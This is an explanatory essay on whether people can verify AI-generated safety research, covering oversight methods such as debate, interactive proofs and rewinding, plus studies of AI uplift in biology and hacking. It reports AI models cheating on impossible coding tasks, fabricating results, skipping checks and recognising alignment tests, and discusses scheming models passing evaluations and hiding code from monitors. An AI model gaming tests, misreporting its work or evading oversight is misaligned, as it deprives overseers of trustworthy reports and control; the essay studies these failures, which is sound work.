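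Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. The technology website All Things How reports that the rate fell to 12.5% when testers added an instruction against cheating. The earlier Opus 4.6 also cheated 45% of the time without the instruction, but still cheated 37.5% of the time with it. Instructions can therefore greatly reduce cheating, but overseers can forbid only the kinds they have thought of.

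Reports on later models are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than its predecessors to leave flawed code unreported. Anthropic also found that the model tended to reason about how its work would be graded, although this seemed to affect its behaviour only modestly. The card gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers. Two involve fabrication, and in two others the model skipped a quick check.

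By contrast, OpenAI found that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI examined real coding tasks from its own employees. In about 1 in 400, the model did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results.

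All these figures include only detected behaviour. They are good evidence that current systems sometimes make their work look better than it is, but they cannot measure how often a system misleads everyone who checks. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as developers give agents work that is harder to check.

### Unfamiliar mistakes and arguments

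AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, it can detect that it is being tested, and the result may be worthless. This takes seconds to fix, but a reviewer used to checking human work might not think to look at file names. Other leaks could be much harder to spot, because language models can pick up clues about who wrote a text that people miss.

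Reviewers can learn about unfamiliar mistakes. Once they have seen one revealing file name, they can check for others. But someone has to discover the first case, so this kind of learning protects less against errors with no visible effects.

The paper is closest to Yudkowsky on the possibility that some arguments may be beyond human reviewers altogether. A safety argument for a highly capable AI system might use concepts that people do not have, or rely on patterns that an agent learned from more data than anyone could read. Developers could refuse to act on any argument they cannot follow, but they would then lose some of the benefit of automating the research, and perhaps the only argument that works.

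The remaining two reasons are the volume of AI research, which may pressure reviewers to work quickly, and the similarity of that research. Copies of one model share a training process, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers also share biases, and separate studies often use the same methods and assumptions. This makes results hard to combine, even when each study is sound on its own.

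### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that has written ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

Start with a 50% chance that the new model is scheming, which is the same as odds of 1 to 1. Each paper describes a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. The new model passes all ten. Each pass halves the odds that it is scheming, so if the tests are independent, the odds become

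(1/2)¹⁰ to 1, or 1 to 1,024

which is a probability of about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten tests depend on a false assumption. If so, they are worthless, because a scheming model passes them as easily as a safe one. A scheming model could then pass all ten tests either by luck, if the assumption is true, or with certainty, if it is false. The probability that it passes them all is

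0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201

A safe model passes all ten in either case, so the odds of scheming are about 0.201 to 1. The probability is 0.201 / 1.201, or about 17%.

The chance that the model is scheming is about 17%. Ten passes are about twice as likely if the tests cannot catch a scheming model as they are if the tests work, so the passes raise the chance that the papers are worthless from 20% to about 33%. If the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is still 50%, and half of 33% is about 17%. Halving the original 20% would give 10%, but that leaves out what the passes show about the tests.

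| Number of papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming with a 20% risk of a shared false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

After the first few papers, more papers that rely on the same assumption barely help. A single extra paper that halved the odds without relying on that assumption would reduce the chance of scheming from 17% to about 9%. Even if the shared assumption has only a 1% chance of being false, ten papers that rely on it leave a 1.1% chance of scheming, about eleven times the figure for ten independent papers.

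The shared assumption in Bowkis and colleagues' example is the persona selection model, a theory about why AI assistants might behave like humans. Another possible assumption is that models behave the same way in tests as they do in use. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's evaluation of GPT-5.5, 22.1% of samples contained at least moderate written signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment. The figures for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex were 17.3% and 11.7%. This does not show that any of these models was scheming. But if a scheming model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, many test results could be misleading at once.

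Overseers can look for shared assumptions, and some are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique. But comparing papers in pairs is not always enough because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do. For example, if someone tosses two coins and records whether the first lands heads, whether the second lands heads, and whether they match, knowing one of these facts does not help in guessing another, but any two of them determine the third.

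The dependence can also appear suddenly. For example, many papers might assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training, an ability known as gradient hacking. If the next agent acquires this ability, the arguments in all those papers fail at once.

People who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, have faced similar problems. Some propose using Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Such a diagram can include only the connections that somebody has thought of. Another option is to have an agent pick out the few most important papers, which leaves less to combine. But the assessment then depends on whether the agent chose well, which is also hard to check.

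### Human research also contains errors

One reply is that human research has undetected errors too. Whole fields have believed things that were false, and nobody thinks this is a reason to stop doing science. Bowkis and colleagues agree about the errors, and even say that at any given moment, most alignment research could be wrong without anyone being able to tell.

Bowkis and colleagues answer that scientists can usually recover from mistakes because later work exposes them. This happens quickly in fields where hypotheses are easy to test, such as physics, and less reliably in fields such as psychology. A mistake in a safety assessment, however, may not be found until after developers have deployed a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that AI errors will be harder to find than human ones, for the five reasons above.

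The second part of this answer is weaker than the first. Human scientists also want the approval of reviewers and funders, and they often share the same training and assumptions. The paper's claim that these problems will be worse with AI agents is plausible, but the paper does not measure the difference. Fewer errors can also get through even as errors become harder to spot. In the first training example above, reviewers ended up catching a much smaller share of errors, yet the share of all work that was wrong and still approved fell from 10% to about 8%. In the second example, it rose from 10% to about 55%. Whether AI research is more or less trustworthy than human research therefore depends partly on whether reviewers reward correct work as reliably as convincing work.

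Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment to find out what kinds of error get past different methods of review. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with the help of AI. But errors planted deliberately may differ from those that arise by accident in training. Wen and colleagues tried a method that examines a model's internal computations for signs of faulty output. The method had scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance on the misleading answers that ordinary training had produced.

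## The view that checking can keep up with AI

Someone can accept that AI systems make subtle mistakes and still expect overseers to catch enough of them. The best-known reason is that, in ordinary work, judging something usually takes less effort than making it. Paul Christiano is the most prominent defender of this view. Other researchers have tried to design procedures that let a weak checker judge a strong AI system even when the system is trying to deceive the checker.

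### Christiano's claim

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano disputes Yudkowsky's claim that people could not check a powerful AI system's plan for saving the world. He calls the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" because practical experience in almost every field of research and development contradicts it. He also argues that safety does not require a single decisive act, and that AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, for example by advancing alignment research or convincingly demonstrating how misaligned systems behave.

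Christiano does not think checking alone will make AI safe. He agrees with Yudkowsky that AI systems may well disempower humanity permanently. He also agrees that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary product failures won't force them to solve it in time. He expects people to depend more on careful reasoning than on trial and error for some of the most important questions. He says his main hopes for alignment do not depend on his point about checking.

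### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people believe that checking is easier than producing because they have the wrong problems in mind. Many of them are thinking of NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are very hard to solve. But this only means that checking is easier than solving for problems chosen because their solutions are easy to check.

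Wentworth's counterexample is about computer programs. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing one that halts is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and then stops will do. But no general procedure can take an arbitrary program and decide whether it halts. Alan Turing's proof from 1936 goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a procedure *H* always predicts correctly whether a program will halt on a given input.
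2. Use *H* to write a new program, *D*, which takes the text of any program as its input. *D* uses *H* to predict what that program would do with its own text as input. If the prediction is that it would halt, *D* runs forever. Otherwise, *D* halts.
3. Now give *D* its own text. If *H* predicts that *D* will halt, *D* runs forever. If *H* predicts that *D* will run forever, *D* halts.

The prediction is wrong in both cases, so *H* cannot exist. Producing an example with this property takes seconds, but the general problem of checking for it has no solution.

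Christiano replied that an overseer does not have to judge every possible program. Suppose someone asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. They may have no idea whether it will ever halt, but they can send it back and ask for another. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile 6.0000001 inches tall is very difficult to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

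An overseer can also demand evidence along with the answer. For example, a claim that a large number is the product of two primes is easy to check if the AI must supply the primes. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that, in theory, if the checker can choose what counts as evidence, checking the answer to a yes-or-no question never needs to be harder than answering it, because the checker can ignore the evidence and repeat the work. This helps little when the overseer could not have done the work.

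### Easier does not mean easy

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth suspects that Christiano believes something stronger than his slogan, namely that checking is generally easy, which would make it safe to delegate almost anything. Wentworth disagrees because he thinks that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't know to look for these faults when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research by AI systems to have hidden faults for the same reason.

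Another researcher replied that this argues against checking being easy, while Christiano claimed only that it is easier than producing. A buyer who overlooks a refrigerator's faults would have even more trouble building a better one. This is a good reply for deciding whether to buy a refrigerator or build one. But an overseer may also have to decide whether to deploy an AI system at all, where the number of faults they miss matters however hard the system would have been to build.

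The two also disagree about how many faults an overseer needs to catch. Wentworth says that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to find every error. If missing one meant a death sentence, he argues, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that the same penalty for including an error would leave nobody feeling competent to write papers either. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching misconduct is enough for delegation to work.

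Whether that is enough depends on how often the AI system misbehaves and what happens when it does. Suppose that each time a system cheats, reviewers have a 20% chance of noticing. If it cheats on 20 tasks and the chances are independent, there is about a 99% chance that they notice at least once, and the developers can then stop using it. But if the system cheats only once and this causes a disaster, there is an 80% chance that nobody notices beforehand.

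Christiano also pointed out that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it. A security hole may be very hard to find in a large program, but other AI systems can search for it and show the overseer where to look. He had looked at some entries in a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after someone pointed them out. Wentworth answered that people would rarely notice the cases where this fails, even if they were common. Christiano replied that software has an independent test, because someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

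However, confirming every reported flaw does not show that no others remain. Wentworth later argued that a single property that is both necessary for survival and hard to check can make it unsafe to delegate alignment. His examples include whether a system is strategically deceptive and whether it builds another AI system.

Christiano's claim is a good guide to most everyday delegation, and the halting problem does not refute it, because overseers can refuse answers they cannot check. But refusing means losing some correct answers, and it doesn't help with answers that overseers wrongly believe they have checked. Wentworth is right that no general law makes checking easy, and this matters most where one missed flaw would be disastrous. One way to help overseers check more answers is to change how the AI system presents them.

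### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, which uses one AI system to expose the errors of another. It works as follows:

1. The overseer asks a question, and two AI systems give opposing answers.
2. The systems take turns making short statements that support their own answer or attack the other one.
3. A judge, who is weaker than either system, decides who won.
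4. Developers train both systems to win.

A long sum shows how this can save the judge work. Suppose the debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers. Each gives one subtotal for the first 512 numbers and another for the rest, and the judge checks that each debater's subtotals add up to their claimed total. Since the totals differ, the debaters must disagree about at least one half, so the judge picks a disputed half and asks them to split it again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge looks up. The judge does about 20 additions instead of 1,023.

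Irving and his co-authors proved that debate can in theory settle any question in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. The judge needs only a reasonable amount of time, but the proof assumes that both debaters argue perfectly.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The debaters could see the whole image, while the judge, a simple classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels the debaters chose, although recognising digits is far simpler than judging research.

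According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the method assumes that the two systems have the right incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them tells the truth. The last assumption depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true on every subject. In the example of the sum, the honest debater can always work out the correct subtotals. But in a long argument, an honest debater might know that the conclusion is false without being able to find which of a thousand steps is wrong. A dishonest debater can win with an argument like this, which researchers call an obfuscated argument.

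### Proofs from a single untrusted system

Chen and colleagues look for a method that does not depend on the AI system being truthful. They build on interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Cryptographers have studied these proofs since the 1980s, but the classic methods require a complete mathematical description of the computation, which human judgement does not have.

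The paper therefore treats human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can see. The task becomes a written procedure that consults the oracle at certain points. For example, the procedure might be to show an expert 10,000 passages from a company's records, ask whether each one is misleading, and report the majority answer. A prover that can predict the expert's judgements claims to have carried out the procedure, and the checker wants to confirm the result without asking the expert all 10,000 questions.

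No protocol can do this efficiently for every procedure. If the result depends on every single answer, the checker has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the procedure is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. One of their protocols works like this:

1. The checker sends the prover random keys for a hash function, which turns a long record into a short fingerprint.
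2. The prover carries out the whole procedure, records every question and answer, and sends the fingerprint of the record.
3. The prover shows, using an older cryptographic method, that it has a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
4. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the checker confirms that they match the fingerprint and puts the same questions to the oracle.
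5. The checker accepts the result if everything agrees.

The fingerprint stops the prover from changing its answers after it learns which ones the checker has picked. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, because a smaller number of errors could not have changed it. The chance that the random sample misses all of them is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ 1/e² ≈ 13.5%

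With 10,000 passages and ε = 5%, the checker asks the expert only 40 questions, and it would ask the same number for a million passages. The chance of missing a false result is about 13%, and asking 120 questions reduces it to about 0.2%. These figures leave out the small chance that the prover defeats the cryptography.

Robustness is a reasonable assumption for a majority verdict. Chen and colleagues argue that the assumption should often hold for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake could overturn would not mean much. They suggest making judgements more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

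But this does not solve the problem that worries Wentworth. Suppose three people judge each of the 10,000 clauses in a contract to determine whether *any* clause is harmful. Two wrong answers about one clause can change the result, so the procedure is only guaranteed to withstand one wrong answer out of 30,000. The checker would need about as many human judgements as the full review. Asking more people about each clause makes each verdict more reliable, but a random sample is still a poor way to find one bad clause.

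Chen and colleagues have another protocol for oracles with a special mathematical structure, such as a suitably encoded database. The prover commits to one polynomial that describes its questions and another that describes the answers. If any answer is wrong, the second polynomial differs from the correct one, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. The checker can therefore test the answers by asking the oracle a single question at a random point. The procedure does not have to be robust, but the oracle must answer questions at points that correspond to no real entry in the database, and nobody knows how to put such a question to a human expert.

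All these protocols require the checker to have a description of the computation, a more basic limit that Chen and colleagues state in their conclusion. In their model, the checker knows exactly what the prover is supposed to do and lacks only the computing power to do it. They leave open whether any protocol could work for tasks that people do not know how to do. An overseer can describe a procedure for reviewing 10,000 passages, but nobody can write down a procedure for discovering a new theory of how AI systems form goals. Interactive proofs could therefore help greatly when checking is laborious, and much less when people do not know what a good answer would involve.

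### Rewinding the AI system

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, take advantage of something that overseers can do to an AI system but not to a person. They can save a copy of its state, ask a question, and then restore the saved copy, which has no memory of the question. In outline, the protocol is:

1. The checker reads the description of the computation once and stores a summary to use again later.
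2. The prover carries out the computation and prepares a full record, encoded so that tampering would affect many parts of it. It does not send the record.
3. The checker saves the prover's state and asks for one small piece of the record.
4. The checker restores the saved state before asking for each further piece.
5. The checker tests whether the pieces fit together, then puts a random sample of the recorded questions to the oracle.

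The effect is like questioning many identical witnesses in separate rooms. A lying prover cannot adjust its answer to one question to fit what the checker has already asked, so the protocol no longer needs the cryptographic fingerprint. An honest prover always passes, while a dishonest one has at most a one in three chance of getting a false result accepted, even with unlimited computing power. If it must pass 26 separate runs, that chance falls to less than one in a trillion.

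Guan and colleagues avoid cryptography because its security depends on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard, and AI systems may find ways to solve those problems. They point to recent results, discovered by AI and still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis if correct. This well-known conjecture concerns how long certain logic problems take to solve.

Their protocol still needs a robust procedure and a description of it. The guarantee also fails if a dishonest prover can store information somewhere that the checker does not rewind. This would be easy to prevent for a model that runs alone on a computer the overseer controls, but much harder for an AI agent that can write files, send messages or use the internet, because the agent could use these to keep information through a rewind.

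The researchers tested the protocol with handwritten digits, as in the debate experiment. Their oracle was a classifier that received six pixels of an image and predicted whether they came from a given digit. The computation took a majority vote over many such predictions about one image. The table gives median results for up to 50 images.

| Judgements in the full computation | Judgements the checker sampled | Checker's time compared with running the full computation |
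|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times as long |
| 1,048,576 | 76 | 4 times as long |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

The checker needed almost the same number of judgements regardless of the computation's size. The checker's running time looks poor for small computations because each judgement was a quick table look-up. If each judgement required a human expert, checking would save time at much smaller sizes. However, the prover took about 60 times as long as the plain computation at the larger sizes.

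The researchers acknowledge that the experiment provides little evidence about real oversight. They selected images for which the vote was robust. Because the computation was only a majority vote, the checker could also have estimated the result without a prover by sampling about as many judgements as it used with one. The protocol becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers, and the experiment did not include such questions.

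### Experiments with AI overseers

The proofs describe what a checker can do if certain assumptions hold. Experiments can show how well AI systems check one another in practice, although the tasks are usually simple. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and its opponent grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or defeat an overseer. In one game, the stronger model hides a malicious feature in some code and the overseer tries to find it.

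They rated general ability on the Elo scale used in chess and estimated how performance in each game changes with that rating. They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a stronger one that becomes the next overseer. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger of two chess players would be expected to score about 91%, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code and 9.4% in a war game. The chance of success fell further as the gap widened.

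These estimates come from simplified games, so a developer cannot use them to predict how often a real safety assessment would be wrong. But they are evidence against the idea that a chain of small steps automatically makes oversight reliable. The method of oversight also made a large difference, with debate succeeding about five times as often as the search for hidden code.

An easier method is to let one model read another's answer and measure how surprised it is. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this with seven fairly small models, the largest of which had about eight billion parameters. One model answered a question. A different model then read the answer, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each token. They calculated

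surprise = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*ₜ)

where *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p*ₜ is the probability that the checking model gave to token *t*. If the answer is a single token with a probability of 50%, the surprise is 2. If the probability is 0.5%, it is 200. The researchers also measured how uncertain the checking model was at each point, whatever token actually appeared there.

They compared how well these signals separated wrong answers from right ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every wrong answer received a stronger warning than every right one. The table covers pairs in which the checking model was more than five percentage points more accurate than the model it checked.

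| How the checking model was used | General knowledge and reasoning | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without a source text | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the answer | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Uncertainty while reading it | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Asking whether the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Comparing it with the checking model's own answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

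The signal can pick up errors even when the answering model was confident. On the test of general knowledge and reasoning, a model of the same size from a different family could be as useful as a much stronger one. The best result that Gorbett and Jana highlight on that test, 0.896, came from two models of about seven billion parameters.

The results for mathematics are less encouraging for Christiano's claim. Asking the checking model whether a solution was right worked poorly, but having it solve the problem again and comparing the answers worked well, so the best check for these models was to repeat the task. Stronger models, which the experiment did not include, may be better at judging a solution directly.

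Disagreement also gives an overseer little information when both models lack the same knowledge, as copies of a single model would. For one pair of models whose accuracy on the trivia test differed by only one percentage point, the surprise score was 0.42, worse than guessing. In every pair Gorbett and Jana tested, the checking model was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so their results do not show whether a weaker model can catch a stronger one's mistakes, as scalable oversight requires.

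### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics is the field where a weak checker comes closest to guaranteeing that a result is correct. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with formal proofs in Lean. According to the technology site The Next Web, OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms, unless Lean itself has a fault. This holds even if the proof is too long for anyone to follow or comes from an AI system that was trying to deceive its readers. Lean is useful to an overseer because the checking program can be far simpler than the system that found the proof.

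People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. For example, it is true that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, but only because there are no such numbers. Contradictory assumptions like these can be much harder to notice in a long theorem. Definitions can also mislead. In Lean's arithmetic for whole numbers from zero upwards, 3 − 5 equals 0 because the result cannot be negative. A reader who expects −2 could misunderstand a theorem that Lean has checked correctly.

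Reading a formal statement is usually much less work than reading the whole proof, so a mathematician can rely on a formalised result after checking the statement and the definitions behind it. The manuscripts without formal proofs need reviewers who can follow the arguments, and there may be few such people for each subject. Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is new or interesting.

The same method is harder to apply outside mathematics. In the discussion below his essay, Wentworth considers software, where tools can prove that a program meets a formal specification. He says that writing down exactly what he wants would often take at least as much work as writing the program. He also imagines an AI system giving him a proof that a particular refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. Even if every step were valid, he could not tell whether the proof's assumptions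 about his values were correct.

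## Are attackers held back by answers they cannot check?

The argument that hard-to-verify output limits misuse assumes that a wrong answer is a serious setback for an attacker. It is if the attacker can try only once or twice. An attacker who can keep trying may not need to know in advance which answers are right, because they can find out by testing them.

### Many attempts and one success

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose an unchecked answer works with probability *p*, and an attacker makes *n* attempts with different answers. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

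1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 5%, two attempts give about a 10% chance of success and fifty give about 92%.

By comparison, an expert might read the answers before trying any of them and recognise nine out of ten wrong ones. If 5 out of 100 answers are right, the expert discards about 85 of the 95 wrong ones, and about a third of the remaining answers are right.

| Attacker | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
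|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who cannot check answers | 5% | 10% | 40% | 92% |
| Expert who discards nine in ten wrong answers | 34% | 57% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The expert is almost six times as likely as the novice to succeed with two attempts, but has only a small advantage with fifty. Being unable to check answers therefore holds attackers back mainly when they have few attempts.

The number of attempts an attacker can make depends partly on how long each one takes. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker needs 20 on average. That takes 20 minutes at one minute per attempt, but more than a year at three weeks per attempt.

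The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked. A person trying fifty keys in a lock knows when the door opens, but an attacker with fifty tubes of clear liquid may have no way to tell which one contains the right product. If they can use only one tube, making more at the same success rate leaves their chance at about one in fifty.

Fear of detection also limits attempts. Suppose that each failed attempt gets the attacker caught with probability *d*, and that otherwise they try again. Even with unlimited time and money, their chance of ever succeeding is

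*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

because every attempt that ends the process is either a success or a failure that gets them caught. With *p* at 5%, this is 84% if the risk of being caught is 1% per failure, 34% if it is 10%, and about 10% if it is 50%.

### When attempts are not independent

Asking the same AI system fifty times may produce fifty versions of the same mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model understands a task well enough for half its answers to work, and a 90% chance that none of them will. The first attempt has a 5% chance of success, but fifty attempts have only a 10% chance of producing a working answer, compared with 92% if each attempt independently had a 5% chance. Consulting a different model won't help if it makes the same mistake.

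Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than they would if they were independent, because people learn from failure. A computer program may stop with a message that names the faulty line, which makes the next attempt more likely to work. A week of laboratory work that ends with an empty tube gives much less information about the cause. AI systems could help attackers in such cases by working out what went wrong.

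The same formula applies to separate attackers. If fifty people each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. A barrier that stops most people may therefore not protect society if many try. However, few people want to cause mass harm, and those who rely on the same model may fail for the same reason.

### The defender's side

Defenders often need to be right every time. If a defender must make 100 decisions and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting them all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 95% chance, they would need to be right about 99.95% of the time, which is about one mistake in every 2,000 decisions.

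An overseer is in this position when missing a single flaw could be disastrous. The same AI system can therefore be useful to an attacker but inadequate for an overseer. An attacker who can easily make fifty attempts can use answers that are right 5% of the time, but nobody should base a safety decision on them.

However, this asymmetry sometimes favors defenders. Attackers have the advantage when they can make many separate attempts, but they lose much of it when one attempt requires many steps. An attacker whose project needs 20 steps to go right has to succeed at all of them, just as a defender has to get every decision right. Defenders may also get several chances to stop one attack. If an intruder has to take ten actions, each with a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, the intruder goes unnoticed only about 35% of the time.

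### Computer intrusion

Computer intrusion and biology, the two fields that cause most concern about misuse, differ in how easily an attacker can test an answer. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) makes a similar comparison between fields of legitimate research. In mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate solution almost immediately and at negligible cost, and methods that generate and score many candidates have made progress on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedical research, each test is slow and expensive, and its result is only partly informative.

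Breaking into a computer is often closer to program search, because an exploit either works or does not, and the attacker can often test it unobserved on their own copy of the program. In phishing, a reply shows that a message worked. Attackers in these cases do not need to understand why an answer is right, so the argument that uncheckable output protects against misuse is weak.

Hard-to-check answers may hold attackers back more in the later stages of an intrusion. Failed attempts on a live system can alert its owner, who may then repair the fault. Intruders cannot easily tell whether anyone has noticed them. Some defenders also set up decoy systems, so an apparent success may be a trap. If an AI system assures an attacker that an action will go unnoticed, the attacker cannot easily check that answer.

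### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices with biology. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the leading ones of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off.

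The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that does not cause disease. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure an amount of RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

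The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help more with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

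Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be a moderate hindrance or a substantial help, but a fivefold improvement seems unlikely. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

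The trial was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on the core tasks. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Lowering them seems reasonable for novices using mid-2025 models, but the result is much weaker evidence about anyone else.

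The trial also shows that "unlimited" attempts can amount to only a few in biology. Among people who grew the cells, the median number of attempts was three with AI and four without it. For assembling DNA, it was two in both groups. An attacker could continue for longer than eight weeks, but would also have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials, which the trial provided.

### A pilot with ten people

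A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had more encouraging results for the AI group, but it provides little evidence either way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees who had never worked in a laboratory to make common laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five used OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five used only the internet.

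Three people in the AI group and one in the internet group completed the three-day experiment on their first attempt. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but it counts only one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, which add up to two.

With five people in each group, one person's unusually good or bad performance could change the result considerably. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so the study does not measure what novices can do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe it as a pilot that was too small to give statistically significant results.

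### Biology without the laboratory

AI made a much larger difference when novices did not have to do laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems related to biological risks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had a scientific background and could program, usually completed one longer task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

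AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a three- to fourfold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of being right, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

Novices with AI outperformed experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On questions about human pathogens, for example, the novices scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. But the experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time.

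AI helped on every set of problems except a virology design task for which the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper. On that task, novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. This result suggests that much of AI's benefit on other tasks may come from finding the right information, although the researchers also accidentally left out part of this task's instructions.

The novices were not good at checking the AI's answers. About 83% of those with AI tried to verify what it told them, but even when they said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. On the molecular biology test, AI models working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of the novices who used them. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

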